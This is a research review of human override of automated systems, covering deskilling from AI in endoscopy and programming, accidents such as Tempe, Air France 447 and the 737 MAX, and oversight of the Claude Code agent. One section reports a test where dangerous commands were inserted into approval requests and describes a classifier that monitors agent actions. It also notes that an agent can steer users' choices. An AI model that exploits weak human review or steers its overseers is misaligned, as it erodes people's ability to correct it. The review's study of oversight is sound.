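The main finding is the fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent in procedures without AI, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the endoscopists all began using AI at about the same time, and no comparison group carried on without it, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall.

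Workload changed after Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, because the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors who hurry find fewer adenomas, but Budzyń and colleagues couldn't check whether anyone was hurrying because they had no data on how long each inspection took.

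The patients also changed after AI was introduced. More of them were men, who have more adenomas, but they were also slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate. Adjusting for sex and for whether patients were over 60 left the result almost unchanged. That adjustment can't account for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients.

Another possibility is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Detection fell the most at the centre with the highest initial rate, from 39.7 to 27.6 per cent, and hardly changed at the centre with the lowest. But it fell at all four centres, so this explanation works only if the whole group had an unusually good autumn.

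The right-hand column of the table gives the strongest reason for doubt. In an analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. Here, detection with AI was 3 points lower than it had been before anyone had AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. If the doctors had only become worse at working without help, turning the AI on should have made up for it. It looks as though something lowered detection both with and without AI, and workload and the mix of patients are the obvious candidates. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that AI looks good in trials partly because exposure to it has made doctors worse in the unaided procedures used for comparison.

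Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors probably hadn't lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced would be unlikely to change much in a few months for unrelated reasons. By the same reasoning, they probably didn't forget how to recognise an adenoma in that time. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the explanation that doctors used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off, which is a lapse of attention. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the missed growths were probably the smaller or less dangerous ones.

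### Results from Norway and Japan

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviewed the medical literature and found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found none in a Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, rather than counting adenomas.

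The six experienced endoscopists found one in 28.3 per cent of procedures before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced endoscopists rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent afterwards. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. The less experienced group's remaining gain almost disappeared when the analysis adjusted for which endoscopist did each procedure.

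For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure of 0.69 is below that interval, so the Norwegian data make a loss that large unlikely. The two studies measured different things, though, and a count that leaves out polyps under 5 millimetres could miss a decline in finding small ones. The beginners' results are harder to interpret because they had roughly another year and a half of experience by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven did 25 procedures or fewer in that phase.

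Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Temporary harm would fit a lapse of attention better than a lost skill, since a faded skill would not return as soon as the software was gone.

A Japanese study makes even the temporary effect less certain. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at a centre that had installed AI in half of its rooms. Over three years, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and the better endoscopists continued to improve. The design was closer to the Polish one, because AI stayed in use in the other rooms. The study was not randomised either, as the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) notes, and three years of ordinary learning could have offset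 some loss of skill.

*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. That seems fair, and perhaps a little generous to the case for deskilling, because so much else changed in Poland. Learning with AI does not have to leave trainees worse off, either. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that training with AI improved the quality of endoscopists' later colonoscopies, although the study covered only six people.

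### Programmers who never learned

The clearest experimental evidence concerns people learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant. All used Python at least weekly, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. The assistant, a chatbot based on GPT-4o, could solve both tasks fully and correctly. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's concepts.

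The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent, according to InfoQ (2026). Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 17 per cent, but they report a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 per cent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not significant. The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which test the skills closest to those a person needs when an AI's code is wrong.

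Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors. The typical programmer in that group ran into three, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Some errors were just typing mistakes, but fixing others required understanding how Trio works.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns:

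| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
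| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

People in the last three rows scored about as well as those without AI, or better. The four people in the third row took the longest yet learned the least. They were busy throughout, but the assistant was solving the problems.

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. Someone who asks how a library works may be more curious, or a better programmer, than someone who asks for the finished code, and might have scored higher anyway. Random assignment supports the overall difference between the randomized groups, but not the claim that a particular way of using AI preserves learning. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern in a logic-puzzle experiment, which tested people without AI before and after a phase in which they could ask it for help. They improved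 less when the help replaced their own reasoning.

Everyone in Shen and Tamkin's experiment started with no knowledge of Trio, and the AI group learned less of it. Shen and Tamkin call this an "erosion" of skills, but no one lost a skill they already had. Participants received a flat fee for a session of about an hour and had little reason to learn a library they might never use again. Programmers who need Trio for their jobs might go back and study it. On the other hand, the chatbot made people formulate questions. Coding agents need less input, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with them.

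Studies of office work also mostly found gains that didn't last, rather than losses of skill. Shen and Tamkin cite experiments by Wu and colleagues, in which AI improved people's posts and emails but not what they wrote alone afterwards, and by Wiles and colleagues, in which consultants could do data science with AI but not once it was gone. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton, which leaves its wearer as strong as before when it comes off. The comparison implies that the consultants gained no lasting skill, not that they lost skill they already had.

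### What happens over months

An hour-long experiment can't show what years of AI use do to a programmer. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) is the nearest thing to a long follow-up. It tracked 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, and looked for patterns typical of AI use in their practice records. Stronger patterns were associated with slower improvement, except among users who had qualified for one of two elite competitions, the ICPC for university students and the IOI for school pupils. Among newer competitors who had reached the ICPC, those who had shifted most towards AI-like practice tended to do better in settings where AI was banned.

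One interpretation is that some people use AI to avoid practice and others to get more out of it, and that a contest without AI picks out the second kind. But the evidence is indirect, because the records don't show who used AI. Codeforces also doesn't supervise its contests, so some of the apparent skill may have come from AI.

It has become hard to keep people from using AI for long enough to test them. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. The researchers had to move to another recruitment platform and record people's screens. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a wider gap in the data that companies and researchers collect on AI, where it is far easier to see people using existing skills than acquiring new ones. The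 paper doesn't claim that AI is eroding learning at scale. But a company could see its output rise for years without finding out whether its junior staff could do the work alone.

### From lost skill to lost authority

A person who can't judge an output has no basis for overruling it. Aghion and Tirole's model shows how a loss of skill shifts real authority to the machine without any change in the rules. Suppose a programmer forms an independent view of half of an agent's changes, and the agent has a proposal ready 90 per cent of the time. The agent's proposal then settles 45 per cent of cases. If the programmer's skill declines until they can judge only a fifth of the changes, that share rises to 72 per cent, even though the programmer still approves every change.

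Deferring would also be the sensible thing for that programmer to do. But each change they accept without examining it is a missed chance to practise, so declining skill may lead to more deferring and further decline. Mitchell and colleagues argue more strongly that "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that developers may train later models on approvals from people who no longer judge well, which would damage those models too.

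Researchers have measured parts of this path. The pilots' survey and the programmers' error counts show that people with automation practise less. There is randomised evidence that people learn a new skill less well when AI does the work, at least over an hour. The evidence that established skills fade is weaker. It comes mostly from comparing pilots who practise more with those who practise less, and in medicine from one study whose result has several other possible explanations.

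The evidence that skill helps people override a machine comes from comparing different people. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about mammograms more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. That shows expertise helps, but not that a radiologist who relies on AI for five years will end up like a beginner. The quiz on Trio tested whether programmers could find errors in code, which is close to reviewing an AI's work, but nobody asked them to accept or reject an agent's changes. Casner's pilots came closest to making an override decision because they had to decide whether to believe an instrument, but the study didn't establish how skilled they had been before.

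No single experiment has yet combined research on whether relying on AI erodes skill with research on whether people need that skill to override it. Such an experiment would assign people to work with or without AI for several months, test their unaided skill at the start and end, and then give them AI outputs with known errors to accept or reject. It should also include a test in which people know the AI is off and have a strong reason to concentrate. If their performance recovered at once, the problem would be attention rather than lost skill.

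### Skills that people can afford to lose

Every generation of tools makes some skills unnecessary. Shen and Tamkin mention accounting software, which freed accountants from raw calculation to work on tax strategy. They also expect remembering exact programming syntax to matter less, and left it out of their quiz because a programmer can correct such errors with a quick search. Few people would want a hospital or an airline to preserve every old skill regardless of the drawbacks. If endoscopists with AI found many more adenomas than they ever had alone, patients would benefit even if the doctors became slightly worse at finding them unaided.

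Losing a skill weakens override when people need that skill to notice the machine's mistakes. Code with faulty syntax usually fails to run, so a programmer who has forgotten the syntax still finds out about the error. But a draft X-ray report that leaves out a fracture looks complete, and only someone who can read the X-ray will notice the omission. Similarly, it may be safe for pilots to forget how to tune a radio beacon if their aircraft no longer needs one. Losing track of where they are is riskier, because they need to know their position to notice that the computer is following the wrong route.

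It can be hard to tell in advance which skills belong in which group, since practising one may maintain another. Ebbatson's expert pilots described mental models of the aircraft that let them fly by hand with little effort, and a pilot who lacks these models will have less attention to spare for working out what has gone wrong. Likewise, writing code by hand may be valuable mainly because it forces people to understand errors. This isn't a reason to keep manual work for its own sake, since in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who typed out the AI's code scored no better on the quiz than people who pasted it in.

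## What happened in practice when a human had to overrule the machine?

Overrides can fail for reasons other than lost skill. In each of the accidents below, someone had the formal authority to overrule a machine, and people still died. Investigators found a different weakness each time: a driver who wasn't watching, a missile crew with a minute to decide and little information, pilots who took over suddenly and misread their situation, and pilots whose corrections the software kept reversing.

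### The test driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person in the car, was there to take over if the software made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds in its 2019 report:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
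|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | The software recognises a hazard in the car's lane and begins a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | The pause ends, the car starts to slow and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause because they worried about false alarms. They relied on the driver to deal with a real emergency, but the car gave no alert until the pause was over. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

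Vasquez had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed. The brakes worked and avoiding her would have taken no unusual skill, but Vasquez didn't meet the first condition for an override, which is noticing the problem in time.

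The NTSB also criticised Uber for cutting the number of people in each test car from two to one and rarely checking the video of its drivers. A second person might have stopped monitoring too, as Skitka's paired students did, but would have made it harder for the driver to watch television unnoticed. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

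### A minute to reject a classification

In March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both airmen. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because of the way it was flying. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, the battery queried the Tornado's identification transponder and got no reply, probably because the transponder had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired, believing they were defending themselves.

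The crew had the authority to hold fire but almost no way to check the classification. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could not see the wider picture of friendly air traffic. Their training had covered generic threats more than false alarms. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change. But waiting could have killed them if a missile really had been coming.

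Ten days after the Tornado was lost, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This suited the heavy missile attacks its designers had planned for. In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false warnings alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. A crew told that the system was 99.99 per cent accurate on friendly aircraft would have had little reason to suspect this.

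Patriot operators now train on this kind of scenario to avoid unwarranted trust in the automation, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). This training may teach a crew to doubt a classification, but they still need a working radio link or more time to find out whether it is wrong.

### A handover at 35,000 feet

Air France Flight 447 was cruising from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the probes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, leaving two co-pilots to fly the Airbus A330 by hand at night while the captain was on a rest break. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, and all 228 people on board died.

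According to the 2012 final report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, the co-pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. At one point the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Recovery required lowering the nose, but the co-pilot kept making nose-up inputs. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but nobody in the cockpit ever identified the stall.

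The instruments made the stall harder to diagnose. Whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose could therefore set the alarm off again, making it seem like the wrong thing to do. The flight director's commands also disappeared and came back several times, and the BEA thought they might have encouraged the co-pilot to keep the nose up.

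The autopilot had already stopped flying, so this was more a takeover than an override. The crew had full authority, working controls and a few minutes to act, but they did not understand what the aircraft was doing. The BEA found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings, so they probably hadn't lost this skill by relying on the autopilot.

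### Pilots who fought the software

The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft noticed a problem almost immediately and tried to correct it. Software called MCAS could lower the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing had added MCAS so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

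On 29 October 2018, that sensor gave a false reading on Lion Air Flight 610. MCAS lowered the nose, and the captain raised it again with a switch on the control column. MCAS could start again five seconds after he released the switch. The captain made more than 20 such corrections, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small to counter MCAS. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

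Two switches beside the throttles would have cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The crew's checklist called for using them, but it described continuous movement, and the stabiliser kept stopping and starting. False stall and airspeed warnings were also distracting the crew, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, concluded in 2019 that Boeing had made wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction.

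Boeing had alerted airlines to the failure by the time Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019, and the flight's crew did use the cut-out switches. By then the stabiliser was already forcing the nose down. The crew tried to move it back with a hand wheel, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel. Flight data suggest that they then restored electrical power so that the motor could move the stabiliser, which also allowed MCAS to act again. All 157 people on board died.

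Ethiopian investigators attributed the crash to MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had triggered it, but objected that the investigators gave too little weight to the actions of the crew, who had left the engines near take-off power and so made the wheel harder to turn. Both explanations can be true. A backup that works only at moderate speed protects pilots less than a checklist implies, because they are likely to need it when they are too busy to manage their speed.

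*HIFuzz* (2023) reports that researchers later found a similar conflict over the controls between an operator and a small drone. They hadn't anticipated it, and found it while testing the drone with unexpected combinations of human actions. Such testing can expose these conflicts before anyone is hurt, but only for the combinations that testers try.

### What 26 accidents and incidents show

Airline crews had struggled against automated controls long before the MAX. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, lists 26 accidents and incidents from 1972 to 2013. In Moscow in 1991, a pilot pushed an Airbus A310's nose down while the autopilot was adjusting the tail to raise it. The aircraft pitched violently several times before the crew recovered. At Nagoya in 1994, the crew of an A300 accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. When they tried to continue descending, the autopilot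 worked against them, and the aircraft stalled and crashed.

Other cases began with a mistake in the crew's own instructions to the autopilot. On the Airbus A320, pilots could set a descent as an angle or a rate in feet per minute, and three of the entries involve confusion between the two. One crew almost landed three miles short of Gatwick in 1988. A pilot approaching San Diego in 1990 set 3,000 feet per minute instead of 3.0 degrees, and someone noticed after the aircraft had dropped well below its proper path. Near Strasbourg in 1992, a crew apparently set 3,300 feet per minute instead of 3.3 degrees and crashed. The autopilot followed its settings, so the crews had to notice their own mistake before they could correct it.

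The percentages in Gawron's review come from other, older sets of data, and the review doesn't calculate how often each cause appears among the 26. One source is a 1996 study by a team from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, which used accident and incident reports and confidential reports from crews. Of the reports, 28 per cent involved incorrect settings, 15 per cent involved improper use of a system, and 6 per cent involved pilots not knowing which mode the automation was in. The FAA team suspected that the last figure was too low, because pilots can't easily report something they were unaware of.

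The other is a 1995 classification by Funk, Lyall and Riley of problems raised in research papers, accident and incident reports and a survey of experts. They put 44 per cent of the citations under the design of automation and 56 per cent under its use. Several of their narrower categories bear on override:

| Problem | Share of citations |
|---|---|
| Poorly designed displays | 13% |
| Pilots focus too much attention on the automation | 8% |
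| Pilots place too much confidence in it | 7% |
| Pilots may not need or maintain manual skills | 4% |
| Pilots place too little confidence in it | 3% |
| Automation usurps pilots' authority | 3% |
| Pilots have difficulty taking over from it | 1% |

These figures measure how often people raised a problem, which may be very different from how often it caused an accident. Difficulty in taking over received 1 per cent of citations but was central to the Air France 447 crash. The categories also overlap. *User Centered Design (VII)* (2021) describes how Read and colleagues analysed 16 official investigations involving automation and found several interacting causes, chiefly pilots' awareness and decisions, operating procedures, the design of the automation and airlines' rules for using it.

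### The overrides nobody hears about

Investigators of the Lion Air crash found a successful override that would otherwise have gone almost unnoticed. On the evening before the crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They cut power to the stabiliser's motor and landed safely in Jakarta. Their written report mentioned unreliable instruments but left out the stall warning and their use of the cut-out switches. The KNKT listed this omission as a contributing factor because it meant neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew how serious the problem was.

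An accident shows that a failure is possible and, if the investigation is good, how it happened, but not how common it is. Gawron's list has three cases of A320 crews confusing angles with rates of descent, and it would be the same whether other crews had made and caught that mistake 10 times or 10,000. The figures on Patriot sorties give some sense of how many chances there were for a mistake, but not of how often an operator looked at a false missile and held fire.

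A child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania happened to produce a record of every decision, including those that turned out well, and information on when the machine was wrong. Researchers need both to estimate how well people override a machine.

### Screeners who rejected wrong scores

Call screeners in Allegheny County decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect warrants an investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that used public records to estimate risk on a scale from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home reached 18, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation. The county later discovered that some scores were wrong because a software fault had fed false zeros into the calculation.

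De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what the screeners did. For example, these are the results for cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15:

| | Displayed score was too low | All other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sent for investigation | Almost 60% | About 30% |
| Accepted for services, of those investigated | More than half | 15% |

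The screeners were much more likely to investigate when the tool had understated the risk, and the social workers who visited those families usually agreed that the families needed help. The screeners investigated cases that should have scored in the highest range at about the same rate, whatever score they had seen.

The screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. When the tool wrongly required an investigation, they went along with it 57 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent of all cases where it required one. They rejected the rest of the wrongly required investigations, even though each rejection needed a supervisor's approval. There was little sign that they noticed when lower scores overstated the risk.

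The screeners used the tool's scores without always following them. Before the tool arrived, they investigated 58 per cent of the cases it would have placed in the highest range, and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent. The increase shows that they weren't ignoring the tool completely, which would also have made them seem good at resisting its errors.

However, the fault wasn't random. A false zero changes a score only if the true number isn't zero, so it would have affected families with more history in the records, and screeners may have had other reasons to worry about them. In a 2022 follow-up with the same main title, Fogliato and colleagues used a statistical model to compare cases with the same correct score, adjusting for the type of allegation and the individual screener. They still found that screeners resisted most of the errors, with a slight automation bias around the supervisor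 rule. When the tool should have required an investigation but didn't, the odds that a screener ordered one were about 20 per cent lower. When it wrongly required one, the odds roughly doubled, but that estimate was very uncertain.

The screeners had several advantages over the people in the accidents. They had heard about the family from the caller and could open the county's records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. The Patriot crew had no such second source. The screeners also had time to check, and they could reject a score, though sometimes only with a supervisor's agreement. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* adds that they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and asks whether people hired later would do as well.

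The screeners also had an easier problem in one respect, because they only had to judge that a family was at greater risk than the score implied. They didn't have to realise that the software was broken, and the fault went on affecting scores while they corrected for it one case at a time. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners might have spotted the fault if the tool had displayed the numbers behind each score, but they might also have trusted those numbers and stopped opening the records.

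In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of discussions among caseworkers elsewhere and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. That would make them most likely to be misled by errors that produce very high or very low scores.

### Approving an agent's every move

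People who work with coding agents face far more decisions than the screeners, and most of them are trivial. For a long time, Claude Code asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. Users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic.

Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93 per cent and described "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Gomes and McPeak describe the same problem for the coding agent Cursor in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*.

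A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue, though. If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 per cent of them. Users' efforts to get rid of the requests are stronger evidence. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let at least some commands through automatically, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

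The best evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, which Anthropic ran through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more requests.

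Fatigue would produce that decline, but it can't be the main reason for the low overall rate, because even the testers who had seen few requests approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands. Many of them may never have read the requests closely. They were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so people might be more careful with a company's production database. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start. To isolate fatigue, the vendor would have to randomize when each tester saw the dangerous command, and the article doesn't say whether it did.

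Anthropic published these results to support a change in its product. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89 per cent. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that this is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that the other 11 per cent would still have gone through.

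In the experiment, the human testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. Requiring both checks would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. We can infer little from this about what a careful expert could add, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. But the result suggests that adding a routine human approval to an automated check may provide very little extra protection.

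### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Users can also supervise an agent by letting it work and stopping it when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people shift towards this approach as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 to about 9 per cent. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.)

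Anthropic interprets this as experienced users still monitoring the agent and having become better at knowing when to step in. The figures are consistent with that, but interruptions may have increased partly because these users approve fewer actions individually. Someone who approves each action can refuse it on the spot and has less need to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start, since those who disliked the agent or kept running into trouble probably left.

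Users' reasons for interrupting are also mixed. In 32 per cent of cases, users were supplying missing technical context or correcting the agent, which is close to an override. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Claude classified the reasons, and Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying conversations to check the classifications. The published figures don't show how many harmful actions the interruptions prevented, or how many the users missed.

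Interrupting also gives people weaker control than approving does. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, approving is level 5, where the computer waits for consent, and interrupting is roughly level 7, where the computer acts and the person can respond afterwards. If an agent makes a bad edit to a file, its user can usually restore the old version. If it deletes a database that has no backup, an interruption a minute later is useless. In Anthropic's sample of actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. For the rest, stepping in late may be good enough, provided that somebody is watching. Vasquez could have interrupted the car in Tempe at any moment, but she had not been watching the road.

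Human attention seems not to go where the work is hardest. In the same sample, people had some involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex. This may be unavoidable, since approving every step is less practical in a long task. Claude Code partly made up for it by stopping for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it stopped more often than people interrupted it. This helps if it stops at the right moments, but it also means that the agent often decides when to consult the person. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches, and the analysts in the farm trial showed how easily an agent can influence that kind of choice.

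Fewer approvals can therefore mean better-targeted oversight, but the usage data don't show that they generally do. The most encouraging figure is that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, but people are evidently reading the plans. Plans are also easier to judge, because users know what they want the work to achieve but may not know whether a particular command is safe.

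Kai, an engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, combines the two approaches. Kai often runs three or four agents at once in auto mode and checks on them when necessary, but goes back to reviewing items one by one when Claude Code comments on other teams' work. That puts the effort where a mistake would affect other people. Approving a plan does not replace this later check, because the agent may not follow the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

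## When does a human override improve the result, and how can that be tested?

Reviewing an AI's work can make the work worse if it leads to too many false overrides. Whether review helps overall depends on three numbers. Let e be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, h the share of those that the person corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that the person spoils with a false override. Without review, accuracy is 1 − e. With review, it is

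accuracy = (1 − e) + e·h − (1 − e)·f

so review raises accuracy only if

e·h > (1 − e)·f

Here is how that works out for 1,000 cases:

| e | h | f | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Accuracy before review | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 60 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 90% | 91.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 40 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 90% | 89.5% |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 98% | 94.3% |

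The reviewer in the second row catches fewer errors, perhaps because their skill has faded, and that alone makes the review harmful. The reviewer in the third row is exactly as good as the one in the first, but now spoils about four outputs for every one they correct because the machine has improved.

Human overrides improve the result overall when h/f > (1 − e)/e, where e is the machine's error rate, h is the reviewer's chance of correcting a wrong output, and f is the chance of spoiling a correct one. If the machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a correct one. If it is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the ratio must exceed 49, so a reviewer who corrects 60 per cent of the errors must spoil fewer than 1.2 per cent of the correct outputs.

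The mammogram study shows how hard this can be. Three in ten suggestions were wrong, so h had to be at least 2.3 times f for overrides to improve the result. The most experienced group just met that threshold, with h at 45.5 per cent and f at 17.7 per cent, and would have beaten the suggestions alone by about one percentage point. For the inexperienced group, h and f were about equal, so they would have done about eight percentage points worse than the suggestions alone.

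The error rate can also change without warning, as it did when a software fault corrupted the child-welfare scores in Allegheny County. If e jumped from 0.02 to 0.30, the reviewer in the third row would go from lowering accuracy by 3.7 points to raising it by 14.5. Constant review can therefore protect against a fault, but the machine would have to be faulty about a fifth of the time for the gains to offset the losses.

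### When one mistake is worse than another

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, which is often unreasonable. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a way to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their criterion combines how often failures happen, how often each party would miss one or raise a false alarm, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. The same reasoning works for override. If correcting an error saves L, spoiling a correct output costs S, and reviewing one case costs c, review is worthwhile when

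e·h·L > (1 − e)·f·S + c

For the reviewer in the third row, that means an uncorrected error has to do more than about four times as much harm as a spoiled output, ignoring the burden of reviewing. The harm from a missed cancer is easily more than four times that of an unnecessary follow-up scan.

Human review can be worthwhile even when it wrongly blocks far more commands than it rightly blocks, if the rare errors it catches are serious enough. Suppose one in 1,000 of a coding agent's commands is dangerous, and people refuse 13.6 per cent of the dangerous ones, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. Suppose they also wrongly refuse 3 per cent of the harmless ones, which is about the most that users' 97 per cent approval rate allows. They would then refuse about 220 harmless commands for every dangerous one they stopped. At a minute each, those mistakes would take less than four hours,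 and reading the 7,350 or so commands at five seconds each would take another ten. Fourteen hours is worth spending to save a customer database, but not to save a file that has a backup.

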